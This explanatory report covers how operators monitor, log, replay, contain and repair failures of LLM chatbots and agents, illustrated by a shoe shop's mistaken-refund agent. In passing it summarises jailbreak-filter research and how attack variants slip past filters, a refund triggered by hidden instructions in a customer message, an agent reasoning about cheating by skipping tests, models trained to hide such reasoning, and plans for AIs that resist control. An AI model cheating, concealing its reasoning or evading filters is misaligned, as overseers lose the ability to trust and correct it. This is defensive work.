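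Suppose the shop switches to a grader that wrongly rejects 3% of correct answers. The reported rate rises from 3.8% to 4.7%, a bigger increase than the real decline would have caused, although the chatbot hasn't changed. This can also happen without the shop knowing if it calls the grader by an alias. The shop should pin the grader's snapshot and keep its prompt fixed. Before any switch, it should have both graders mark the same saved answers and people mark some of them too.

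The monitoring software can also fail silently. Wu's observer had ten such failures during development, including one in which its connection to the live alerts did nothing. In the earlier study, Wu found 67 checks that had run on empty text for months. The observer raised no alarms in 12 days of live use, but Wu did not count this as success because there were no alarms to check for accuracy. An operator can test its alarms by planting a known wrong answer and checking whether the alarms go off.

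### User reports

User reports helped expose the faults at OpenAI and Anthropic, and they can reveal problems that no one thought to test for. But only some users send them. A workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when unhappy. A customer who believes the 14-day answer may keep boots that don't fit without reporting anything.

User reports are more useful to large operators than to small ones. Suppose one wrong answer in 50 leads to a complaint. At 1,000 requests a day, a rise in wrong answers from 2.0% to 2.8% increases complaints from about three a week to four, which nobody would notice. At 100,000 requests a day, complaints rise from 40 a day to 56, and staff could see the change within days. This works only if users remain equally likely to complain about a wrong answer, and a news story about the chatbot could easily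 change that.

The operator should count complaints per thousand requests for each version and route, and check a sample of the complaints against what the chatbot wrote. The operator can then add each confirmed failure to the fixed test set.

Staff can also read the product as users do. Wu set aside 30 minutes a week for this, and over two further months the reading found more failures than the automated checks did.

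### Alarms on agents' actions

An agent can write a reassuring message after doing the wrong thing, or do nothing at all. Wu examined 24 past incidents for the observer, and 16 of them left no user-facing text for it to read. One involved a program that stopped without warning. To detect such failures, operators have to monitor actions and check for expected ones that didn't happen.

Passing tests is weak evidence that an agent worked properly. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 records of agent runs, drawn from seven agent frameworks and two sets of security-related tasks. These were research tasks, so the proportion may differ in live products.

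Commey recommends measuring how often each tool succeeds and having people review actions that can't be undone. The shoe shop could set an alarm for any refund above £200, for more than ten refunds in an hour, or for a nightly stock check that hasn't finished by 6 a.m. These alarms don't depend on an AI grader and work even if the agent's message to the customer looks normal.

They would still miss a £40 refund to a customer who wasn't entitled to one. To find it, the shop has to compare its refunds with its orders and returns policy.

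## What must be recorded to reconstruct a failure?

Suppose the shop compares its refunds with its orders and finds that three weeks ago its agent refunded £40 for boots bought 45 days earlier, although the shop accepts returns for only 30 days. The agent had searched the shop's website for the returns policy and found a page left over from Christmas, when the limit was 60 days. It then called the refund tool and told the customer that her money was on its way.

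Somebody has since deleted the Christmas page. If an engineer sends the agent the same request today, the search finds the current policy and the agent refuses the refund. The engineer can explain the £40 refund only if the shop kept a record of Tuesday's run.

### The contents of the log

| Field | What it holds in this case | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The model name the agent requested and the name the provider returned | Operator, but only the provider can confirm the weights |
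| System prompt and harness versions | The instructions and software in use that Tuesday | Operator, for the parts it controls |
| Full input | Every earlier message, plus any stored notes about the customer | Operator |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, seed and length limit, as sent | Operator |
| Retrieved text | The wording of the Christmas page and its rank in the search results | Operator |
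| Tool calls and results | The purchase date from the database, and the order number and amount sent to the refund tool | Operator |
| Filter decisions | Whether a filter removed the current policy page | Operator for its own filters, provider for the rest |
| Route | Which model and server handled each step | Operator for its own router, provider for the rest |
| Times | The start and end of each step, with retries listed separately | Operator |
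| Final effect | The £40 payment in the payment company's records | Operator or payment company |

The final effect of the agent's action needs its own entry because the agent could promise a refund that failed, or a retry could pay the customer twice. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping details of each tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it. It also recommends keeping complete inputs and outputs for the model and every component around it, and a change log for each new version.

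The log should record what the software did, which may differ from what its developers intended. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 runs of agents on invented financial tasks. The logs gave a temperature of 0 for Anthropic's models, but the software had never sent those models a temperature. When the software could not find a valid decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default such as "investigate", and the logs did not distinguish these defaults from real decisions. The software also rewrote the logs of cases where the decision varied and left the tool results empty, which removed the evidence an engineer would most want.

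Standard monitoring tools may leave out most of the useful content. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, from the open monitoring software project OpenTelemetry, defines common names for the fields in such logs, though the project still labels the conventions as in development. They include separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded, which would show if a name had been redirected to another model. But OpenTelemetry advises toolmakers not to capture system prompts, messages or outputs by default, because they are large and often sensitive. Recording tool arguments and results is also optional.

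With the default settings, the shop's log could show that the agent called the refund tool at 14:07, but not the order or the amount. Even the optional field for retrieved documents requires only each document's identifier and relevance score. The identifier of a deleted page helps little unless the shop kept the text elsewhere. A hash would show that the text had changed but could not recover the earlier figure of 60 days.

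Although the operator can't record the provider's batches, kernels, internal routing or hidden reasoning, it can record the identifier that the provider returns with each response and use it to ask the provider to look up the request, if the provider still has it.

### Three ways to reproduce the refund

| Method | What success proves | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | The recorded conditions are enough to produce the identical output | The same weights, deterministic serving software, the full input, the settings and any seed |
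| Replay with saved tool results | The agent can repeat the failure when it receives the same information | The text of every tool result, and a rule for calls that are not in the log |
| Statistical reproduction | The failure recurs at a measurable rate under stated conditions | Many runs, a test environment that resets after each one, and a clear definition of the failure |

A shop that rents its model can rarely replay a run exactly, but if it saved the Christmas page, an engineer can rerun the agent with the saved tool results. The harness then returns Tuesday's search results instead of searching the website again.

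The agent may then request information it did not request on Tuesday, such as the customer's delivery address. If the log does not contain it, the harness must either stop or query a test database. Khatchadourian therefore recommends an explicit rule for such requests. Stopping keeps the replay close to the record, while querying the database lets it continue under conditions that may differ from Tuesday's.

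Engineers can also save the model's outputs and play them back, so that only the ordinary code between the steps runs again. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives four conditions for a faithful replay of this kind:

1. The task, starting state, code and configuration stay fixed.
2. The code between the steps always does the same thing with the same inputs.
3. The log holds every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run.
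4. The replay software checks that each request matches the recorded one before it returns the saved result.

Playback uses the model's recorded outputs, so it works even if the model isn't deterministic. For the same reason, a successful playback gives no evidence about how the model would behave if it ran again.

Replaying every step from the record can't test a repair to a tool, because the tool never runs. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that replays some steps from the record and runs others live. In one of its six test incidents, an agent bases the size of a refund on the order number. The researchers replayed the model's first step from the record and ran the refund tool live. The test failed with the original tool and passed with one that capped refunds. Tests for the other five incidents also failed before the repair and passed after it, but all six incidents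 were three-step tasks with simulated models, and the researchers wrote the faults, repairs and tests together.

Chronicle raises an error if a replayed step runs more or fewer times than it did in the record, but it can miss a change in the order of steps. Chawla and Koul also warn that a live tool with destructive effects should run in a sandbox, a test copy isolated from real systems. Otherwise, replaying the shop's wrong refund might pay the customer another £40.

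A log can also miss hidden state, information that affects later steps but does not appear in the messages. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They reran the model's code without calling the model again. With the settings they reconstructed, 42 reruns matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test result. When they also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched.

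Most of the 29 initial mismatches looked minor. In 25, the first difference was in text about when a login token expires, and 24 of those are known to have ended with the same database changes and test result. The other four printed the right output and got the same test result, but left different data in the database.

Two reconstructions that passed every check could still behave differently if the run continued. In one AppWorld case, resetting the generator made every login produce the same token. Logging out then blocked a token that the next steps needed, so creating a playlist failed. Without the reset, the tokens differed and the playlist was created. An engineer who wants to resume the refund run halfway may therefore need its login state as well as its messages.

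To reproduce a failure statistically, the engineer has to decide what counts as the same failure. Khatchadourian ran Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 data-repair cases. The model made the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, all three runs ended with the decision to quarantine a faulty record, but only the first called the tool that alerts a person. For the shop, the failure is a refund outside the 30-day limit, regardless of which tools the agent called or in what order.

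The number of runs also affects how consistent an agent appears. If an agent makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%. Eight runs all agree only 43% of the time.

### Why an old seed stops working

A seed fixes the sequence of random draws, but the model's probabilities determine which token each draw selects. In the earlier boots question, "30" has a probability of 95.3% and "14" has 4.7%. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and chooses "30" if it is below 0.953 and "14" otherwise. A seed that produces 0.96 gives the wrong answer every time.

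Now suppose the provider replaces the snapshot and the probability of "30" rises to 97%. The same seed still produces 0.96, but that draw now selects "30". The failure seems to be gone, although one customer in 33 will still read "14". New serving software can also hide the failure by shifting the probabilities slightly or by turning the same seed into a different draw.

Providers don't guarantee that a repeated request will return the same output, even when nothing has visibly changed. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes seeded outputs as "(mostly) deterministic", and Microsoft warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and system fingerprint both match. OpenAI says the configuration behind the fingerprint may change a few times a year, but Ristea and Mavroudis saw dozens of fingerprints per dated snapshot within three months. Providers may also remove the seed option.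 In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user on OpenAI's forum reported that OpenAI had deprecated it in one API and left it out of a newer one.

The shop should still log the seed, since this takes almost no effort and the seed is useful while the snapshot and software stay the same, but the seed can't replace the saved output.

### What happened and what caused it

The log can establish what happened even if three thousand reruns fail to reproduce the refund. The payment record shows that the shop paid £40, the database result shows that the purchase was 45 days old, and the saved search result shows that the agent received a page with a 60-day limit.

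The log is weaker evidence of why the agent issued the refund. The agent's input included the Christmas page, the customer's complaint and a system prompt that may have encouraged generosity, and any of these could have contributed to the decision. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes AI incident analysis as still nascent.

A harmful action is often caused by an earlier step than the one that carries it out. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of an agent that issues a refund because a customer's message contains hidden instructions. The agent decides to issue the refund in the step before it calls the refund tool. Other models are poor at identifying the faulty step from a transcript; the best accuracy on a benchmark Shah cites was about 14%.

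Shah's method keeps the run as recorded up to a chosen step, then has the model redo that step and everything after it many times. If the bad outcome becomes much rarer, the step may have mattered. But redoing an early, irrelevant step also redoes the later decision that caused the failure, so the early step can look responsible too. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a fresh attempt still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. Shah has checked the method against artificial systems with known causes, and used imitation tools in place of real ones.

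The software can also replace a tool result, which suits the refund case better. Suppose the engineer runs the agent 200 times with the Christmas page and 200 times with the current page, and changes nothing else. The agent issues the refund 184 times with the Christmas page and three times with the current one. The difference is 90.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 86 to 95, which is strong evidence that the Christmas page makes the refund more likely. If the provider has retired Tuesday's snapshot, this result applies to its replacement and is only indirect evidence about the original refund.

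Editing a saved conversation can unintentionally change what earlier reasoning is preserved. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 changes how one of its APIs preserves reasoning when a developer edits earlier parts of a conversation. An engineer who swaps the policy page should check that both sets of runs keep the same earlier reasoning.

### The model's stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep a record of this reasoning, which can contain a false assumption or an explicit plan. They cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning revealed its plan to cheat by skipping software tests.

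A model's written reasoning isn't a reliable account of what produced its action. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which the written reasoning did not match the process behind the answer, and a study in which penalising models in training for reasoning about cheating taught them to hide it.

Suppose the agent wrote, "The purchase is within the 60-day limit, so a refund is due." The engineer can check that the saved page gives a 60-day limit, then compare runs with the old and new pages. The agent issued 184 refunds with the 60-day page and three with the other, which supports the stated reason. If it had issued about 180 with either page, the engineer should look for another cause, such as the system prompt, even if the agent's explanation sounded plausible.

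Asking the agent today why it issued the refund provides even weaker evidence, because it would write a new explanation from whatever text it receives, possibly using a different model snapshot.

### Personal data in the log

The full record of the refund includes the customer's name and purchases, and perhaps a remark that the boots hurt after a foot operation. The shop needs some of this to investigate, but each copy increases the risk of a leak.

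Redaction removes personal details before storage. Chronicle does this as it records, and tries to keep the structure that later tests need. But redaction can also remove evidence. For example, if the software blanks out all dates, the engineer can't see that the purchase was 45 days old. Redaction also changes the request, so the model may fail on it at a different rate. Replacing details consistently, such as using one invented name throughout the conversation, preserves more information than blanking them out.

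Ezell and colleagues suggest asking users to share diagnostic information, in advance or after an incident. Asking afterwards works best for failures that users complain about. A customer who was refunded £40 by mistake has little reason to help, so a log containing only what users agreed to share would probably include few mistaken refunds.

Restricted access keeps the whole record but limits who can read it. For live products with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference in the main log, so that each can have its own access rules. Restricting access can slow an investigation, as Anthropic found in 2025, and a breach of the separate store would still expose everything in it.

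Deleting records quickly limits how much data can leak, but it can also destroy evidence of failures that are discovered late. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after it detected a violation of its usage policies. If the shop followed the same 30-day rule, it would have nine days left to save the record of a refund from three weeks ago. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with some approved customers to store nothing by default, so an investigator might have only the operator's copy. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer retention for riskier uses, including agents that can make purchases.

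Once the shop declares an incident, it should suspend deletion of only the relevant records, since suspending all deletion would defeat the purpose of short retention. The relevant records include Tuesday's run, the Christmas page from a backup, the prompt and harness versions, and other refunds issued while the page was online. The shop should also ask the provider to preserve its records, and run any tests before the snapshot's shutdown date.

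These measures work best together. The shop could keep versions, times and payment records for a long period, and full conversations for a few months under restricted access. It could redact card numbers from the start, because they are dangerous to store and don't help explain the refund.

### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep the logs those systems generate automatically, as far as the logs are under their control. Providers must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly on personal data, sets a different rule. The provider is the company that develops the high-risk system or has it developed under its own name, which may not be the company that trained the model. IAPP notes that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations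 that use such systems.

These duties do not apply yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The shop's refund agent would probably fall outside the rules anyway, because the high-risk category mainly covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing.

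The Act lists specific log contents for remote biometric identification, which matches people's faces or other features against a database. Logdy, a logging software vendor, quotes part of the list, including "the input data for which the search has led to a match". Articles 19 and 26(6) set how long companies must keep logs but don't require the logs to hold enough to replay a failure, so an operator could keep its logs for six months and still lack the text of an outdated page.

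IAPP also observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies, but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anybody knows how to retrieve its logs. The shop can check this before an incident by picking an old refund at random and asking an engineer to reconstruct it.

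## How can operators contain and fix a failure they cannot reproduce?

The shop used its log to explain the £40 refund, but some failures remain unexplained even with complete records. Suppose the shop checks four weeks of refund requests and finds that the agent wrongly paid 80 out of 10,000, or 0.8%. The policy pages were correct this time. An engineer reruns three of the failed requests, and the agent refuses all three.

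The shop can still respond in a fixed order:

1. Judge how severe the failure is.
2. Preserve the records and a copy of the system as it was.
3. Limit how many customers the failure can reach.
4. Test possible causes.
5. Correct the likeliest one.
6. Verify that the failure rate has fallen.
7. Review what happened.

O'Reilly's *What to Do When AI Fails* (2020) suggests two measures of severity. The first is the impact of an error multiplied by its probability. The shop's 80 wrong refunds of £40 each cost it £3,200 in four weeks, which is a nuisance. Sending 80 customers' addresses to strangers would have been an emergency at the same failure rate. The second measure is preparedness, because an organisation that has anticipated a failure and limited its effects can respond with less effort.

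The shop should save its records before it changes anything, because every fix alters the system the engineer needs to study. If harm is spreading quickly, one person can stop it while another saves the records.

### Containment before diagnosis

If a shop's AI agent is approving wrong refunds, the shop can stop the losses by disabling the refund tool, even if it doesn't know why the agent approves them. The cause could be in the prompt, the order database or the model, but the money leaves only through that tool.

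*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) makes the same distinction between containment and remediation, which fixes the underlying problem and may require long experiments. The paper is about catastrophic risks and is meant for companies that develop the most capable models, but many of its corrections also suit a shop.

| Correction | Speed | Reach | Side effects | Who can apply it |
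|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable a tool or feature | Minutes, if a switch exists | Every failure that acts through the tool | Customers lose the feature, and the agent may promise refunds it can't make | Whoever runs the harness or the tool |
| Pass cases to people | Minutes to hours, if staff are free | The cases the operator selects | Delays, wages and human mistakes | Operator |
| Change a prompt or filter | Minutes to edit, hours or days to test | Requests that the new wording or rule covers | New errors or refusals elsewhere | Operator for its own, provider for the rest |
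| Restrict access | Minutes | Chosen users, or a set number of requests an hour | Harmless users lose access too | Operator or provider |
| Roll back | Minutes for a saved prompt, about a day for GPT-4o | Everything that changed since the old version | Old faults return and improvements disappear | Whoever controls the old version |
| Retrain | Hours at Cursor, months for a new base model | Everyone who uses the new weights | Possible regressions on any task | Whoever can train the model, usually the provider |

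An operator can combine these measures. For example, the shop might disable the refund tool and pass refund requests to staff. At about 357 requests a day and five minutes each, staff would spend about 30 hours a day on refunds, so the shop could probably keep this up only briefly.

Withdrawing a whole model is the broadest correction, and it becomes harder as more businesses depend on the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before either had many products built on it. They advise developers to agree on fallbacks with customers in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

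### Versions that nobody can recall or restore

A developer that releases a model's weights for download can't apply most of these corrections to other people's copies, because those copies run without a connection to the developer. The developer can remove the download page and publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Tech Policy Press (2024) describes the developer's options as minimal or non-existent for such models. O'Brien and colleagues point out that most large deployments run on rented cloud computers, so the cloud company could shut down a harmful copy there, though not one on a private machine.

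An operator that rents a model can't roll back to an old snapshot once the provider retires it, because the operator never held the weights. The provider may still have them, but the operator can't make it serve them. The operator therefore needs to test a second model while the first still works. An open-weight model is one option, because the operator can keep its own copy and return to it at any time.

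### How well quick filters generalise

A filter is often the fastest way to correct bad text, but a narrow one misses rewordings and can block correct answers. If the shop blocks answers that contain "14 days", the chatbot can still write "two weeks", and the filter also blocks correct answers saying that delivery takes 14 days.

The best measurements of quick filters come from research on jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to produce content its developer has prohibited. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave several defences one successful example of each of six types of attack. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example. The strongest defence further trained an existing filter on the imitations and harmless requests.

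This defence cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types by 99.6% on average, and of unseen variants by 93.6%, so about one in 16 of the variants that used to work still did. Without the imitations, 12% of all the test attacks succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. Filters based on text patterns, which resemble the shop's "14 days" rule, did well on the original types but noticeably worse on variants.

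All the defences also increased refusals of harmless requests. Peng and colleagues call the increase acceptable, and minimal for the strongest defence, a filter. But they trained that filter on harmless requests from the same collection they used to test it, and they acknowledge that this probably helped. A company whose customers write differently could see more false refusals. The variants were also fixed in advance, whereas real attackers can study a new filter and look for its gaps.

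Later work shows that a filter can adapt quickly only if somebody notices the failure. In tests reported in *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a widely used filter blocked 72% of harmful requests in plain language but only 12% of the same requests in one unfamiliar form. The paper's own filter detects unusual-looking inputs and trains on them, and it reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of two updates.

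In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AdaptiveGuard on six newer threats. Two were harmful topics in ordinary wording, and AdaptiveGuard's detector never reacted to either. On one of these topics, AdaptiveGuard scored 18.8 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed threats and false alarms, while Ming and colleagues' system scored 99.1.

One system updates a commercial filter at the security company Sangfor. After staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, software generates training data, retrains the filter and tests it. This takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

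The updates also reduced false alarms on the new threats. In a test on gambling requests, the original filter caught 43% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 18% of harmless ones. After the update, it caught 99% and wrongly flagged 1.5%. Sangfor releases an update only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. These losses could add up over many updates, but in these six rounds no earlier threat's score fell more than 1.5 points below its first result.

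These are a vendor's measurements of its own product, and the 16 to 24 hours exclude the time before anybody notices the threat. Filters planned over a longer period can cause very few refusals. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's improved filter flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a shadow deployment, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version, or 50 requests in every 100,000 instead of 380. Sangfor's 1.5% isn't comparable with this rate because it is the share of harmless requests flagged in a test set for a single threat.

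Developers can also design filters to allow for later changes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the earlier Anthropic system, which generates training data from plain-language rules about permitted and prohibited content. Developers can therefore respond to a new threat by revising the rules and retraining the filter.

### Finding the cause without exact replay

With the losses contained, the engineer can look for what the failed requests have in common. He compares the 80 wrong refunds with the other 9,920 decisions to find the failure rate for each group of requests, such as those from phones. Looking only at the failures is misleading, because 90% of them might come from phones simply because 90% of all requests do.

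Suppose he finds this:

| Customer's recent orders | Requests | Wrong refunds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9,500 | 16 | 0.17% |
| Two or more | 500 | 64 | 12.8% |

The shop can now narrow its containment so that staff handle only requests from customers with two or more orders. There are about 18 of these a day, and they take an hour and a half of staff time instead of 30 hours. The agent can resume handling the rest if the shop accepts about one wrong refund every two days while the investigation continues.

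The comparison shows where the failures concentrate but not why. The agent may be confusing the dates of two orders, or these customers may belong to a loyalty scheme with its own prompt. If the engineer tried many ways of dividing the requests before finding this one, he should also check it on a later week's data.

Next he lists what changed shortly before the failures began. Suppose the shop had edited the system prompt, updated the order database tool and adopted a new snapshot. Reversing all three might stop the failures, but he would not learn which change mattered. Instead, he reverses one at a time in a test copy and runs 100 requests from customers with several orders in each configuration:

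| Configuration | Wrong refunds in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Current system | 13 |
| Old prompt, everything else current | 12 |
| Old database tool, everything else current | 0 |
| Old snapshot, everything else current | 14 |

The differences between 12, 13 and 14 could easily be due to chance, but the drop from 13 to 0 could not. The engineer has strong evidence that the database tool is at fault, although he never reproduced a particular customer's refund. He needed few runs because he had first found a group of requests with a high failure rate. On ordinary requests, where the failure rate is 0.8%, he would need nearly 1,000 runs per configuration to have an 80% chance of detecting the same repair.

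Two changes may cause a failure only in combination, as OpenAI suspected with GPT-4o. Reversing either change would then bring the number of failures to zero, which could lead an engineer to think there were two separate faults. To check, the engineer can start from the old system and test each change alone, then both together. If the failure appears only with both, the combination is the cause. If the faults were independent, reversing one change would lower the failure rate but not bring it to zero.

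The shop can't reverse the provider's changes, but it can send the same requests through another company that hosts the current model. A large difference in failure rates would suggest that the problem is in the provider's serving software or filters. If the failure never appears in the test copy, the engineer can reverse a change for a random half of live requests while staff approve every payment.

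### Verifying the repair

Suppose the engineer had not found the group with the high failure rate, and tests his repair on 200 ordinary requests. None fails. If the repair did nothing and the rate is still 0.8%, the chance of this result is:

(1 − 0.008)^200 ≈ 0.20

A useless repair would therefore pass this test one time in five. To exclude a rate of 0.8% with 95% confidence, he needs enough clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

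n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.992) ≈ 373

The 3/n rule gives almost the same answer, 375. Even after 375 clean runs, he has shown only that the failure rate is probably below 0.8%. A repair that halved the rate to 0.4% would produce 375 clean runs about 22% of the time.

If one of the 373 runs fails, he shouldn't dismiss it as a fluke, because an unrepaired system would produce at most one failure in 373 runs about 20% of the time. A test that allows one failure needs about 590 runs, and he has to choose it in advance. If he plans for 373 runs and extends the test to 590 only when a failure appears, a useless repair passes about 8% of the time instead of 5%.

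Testing only customers with several orders is much quicker, because their failure rate is 12.8% and 22 clean runs are enough. But those runs don't cover the 16 wrong refunds to customers with one order, which may have a different cause. Ruling out the 0.17% failure rate among those customers would take nearly 1,800 clean runs.

The engineer also has to test customers who are owed a refund, because an agent that refused everybody would otherwise pass every test. Running the shop's fixed test set would also show whether the repair has made other answers worse.

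The last check uses real requests. Collecting 375 decisions will take three weeks if the shop restores the agent for 5% of refund requests, but just over a day if it restores the agent for everyone and has staff check each payment. Staff should keep checking until the results are in. Gruetzemacher (2026) similarly argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that, in far more dangerous incidents, lifting containment before removing the threat recreates the conditions that existed before.

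Sometimes an operator never confirms the cause of a failure. Anthropic, for example, rolled back its token-selection code on Sonnet 4 without reproducing the fault there. Rolling back is a reasonable precaution when the old version is known to work, but the operator should record the cause as unconfirmed and keep watching for the failure.

### Authority to shut a system down

These steps go faster if the operator has decided in advance who will take them. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a written plan that names the response team, including legal and communications staff, and states which decisions each person can make. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that developers need defined thresholds for action, supported by continuous logging and monitoring.

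In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, a model begins to give strange answers at 1 a.m. An automatic limit cuts off most users when more than 3% of answers are unsatisfactory. By 5 a.m. the team on duty has found evidence of a hack, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader shuts down the model without calling them, because the plan allows it.

Software should make the decision when people would be too slow. In 2012, a fault in the trading firm Knight Capital's software cost it $440 million in under an hour. But a false alarm can trigger an automatic shutdown, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild measures and a high one for drastic ones. The shop could require approval for further refunds after ten in an hour, and disable the tool only after fifty.

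Junior staff may notice a problem first. Any worker on Toyota's production line can trigger a pause, and Amazon lets customer-support agents withdraw a product after reports of defects. The shop could likewise let any support worker disable the refund tool, since disabling it by mistake would slow refunds for a few hours. Turning the tool back on should probably require a manager's approval.

A provider whose contracts promise customers a minimum uptime may hesitate to withdraw a dangerous model, or may restore it too soon. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend exceptions to these promises for serious incidents.

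The number of published response plans has grown since 2023, but mostly for extreme cases. In December 2024, Tech Policy Press found no detailed plans for incidents after release in the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Gruetzemacher lists later frameworks from the research organisations RAND, Apollo Research and CLTR for AI systems that escape human control. Gruetzemacher also proposes a framework, with automatic circuit breakers for accidents and deliberate, gradually stronger measures against a system that resists control. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still lists response playbooks among the work organisations could do. An ordinary business with a faulty refund agent will have to write much of its own plan.

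### Rehearsals and reviews

A rehearsal can show whether the plan works before anyone needs it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend training staff on likely incidents, rare but severe ones, and strange, unexplained behaviour. The shop could ask a support worker to disable the refund tool in a test copy and time how long it takes. It might discover that only one engineer has the password, or that refund requests go to an inbox nobody reads.

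After a real incident, reviewers should establish the root cause and why earlier checks missed it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest bringing in outsiders to check the conclusions. Many software companies also hold reviews without trying to assign blame, because people who fear punishment may leave out details that would explain the failure.

Suppose the worker who updated the database tool had skipped a test to meet a deadline. It would be more useful for reviewers to ask why the shop's software let an untested update reach every customer, and why four weeks passed before anyone compared refunds with orders, than to stop at blaming him. Blame would leave the next worker free to do the same. After such a review, the shop could block untested updates, compare refunds with orders every night, and add customers with several orders to its fixed test set.

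## When is rapid response enough, and when must failure be prevented?

The shop lost £3,200 to wrong refunds before anybody noticed, and it could absorb the loss while it looked for the cause. If the agent had instead sent 80 customers' home addresses to strangers, nothing the shop did afterwards could have made them private again. An operator that can't prevent every failure has to decide which ones it can accept and fix afterwards.

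### The case for response

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic argument for response in *Searching for Safety* (1988), a book about technological risk. He contrasts anticipation, predicting dangers and preventing them, with resilience, the ability to recover from dangers that nobody predicted. If people must prove that something is safe before they try it, they can't run the trials from which they would learn what is safe. One of his examples is jogging, which raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it overall. A ban on any added risk would forbid jogging and leave people less healthy.

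Model updates involve the same choice. Suppose a new snapshot corrects a hundred of the chatbot's wrong answers and introduces three new ones. A shop that rejects any update with a regression avoids the three new errors but keeps the hundred old ones.

Trying to foresee every failure is also expensive. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If the shop distinguishes 200 types of request, it needs six million graded answers, which would cost between $60,000 and $300,000 at Commey's prices for AI graders. It would have to pay again after every significant change, and its list of request types would still leave out requests nobody had thought of.

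Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the idea of resilience to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They point out that a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so restricting the model is a weak defence against fraud. Email filters and alert staff can catch a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it. They also argue that experts disagree too much about AI's future for governments to base policy on one forecast, and that society should strengthen defences that would help under many different forecasts. Much of this work takes place before any harm occurs, so resilience in their sense includes preparation as well as response.

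OpenAI bases its case for gradual deployment on experience with a model trained for long tasks. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by staff revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had not covered. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and restored limited access. The faults in GPT-4o and Claude Code also got past their makers' checks, which supports the case for gradual deployment.

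This kind of learning works only if somebody notices the failure and the damage is small enough to recover from. Wildavsky himself accepted anticipation for dangers that people can predict well and know how to prevent. The shop can predict that an agent with permission to delete the order database might delete it, and can easily prevent this by withholding the permission.

### The case for prevention

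Some harm is complete before anyone can respond. For example, an agent can send out a file of customers' addresses in a second. Other harm develops slowly but can't be reversed, as when a patient dies after weeks of bad advice. Operators also can't respond to harm they don't notice, such as a wrong answer that customers believe. And some harm grows faster than people can react, as Knight Capital's trading losses did.

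David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee who led the writing of the company's safety reports, argues that AI developers should work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. He wants enough redundancy and slow, careful planning that an ordinary human error can't lead to disaster (Engadget, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

A safety case is one way to organise such planning. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Clean test results are not enough to make this argument, because the tests may have missed the danger.

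That proposal doesn't cover companies that build products on other developers' models, but the shoe shop could use the same method on a small scale. Suppose the shop claims that its agent can't pay out more than £500 a day in wrong refunds. As evidence, it shows that the payment company enforces a £500 daily limit, that test payments above the limit failed, and that the agent can't access the account that sets the limit. This argument still holds after the provider replaces the model. A claim that the agent rarely makes mistakes would rest on tests of one snapshot, so the shop would have to test again after each replacement.

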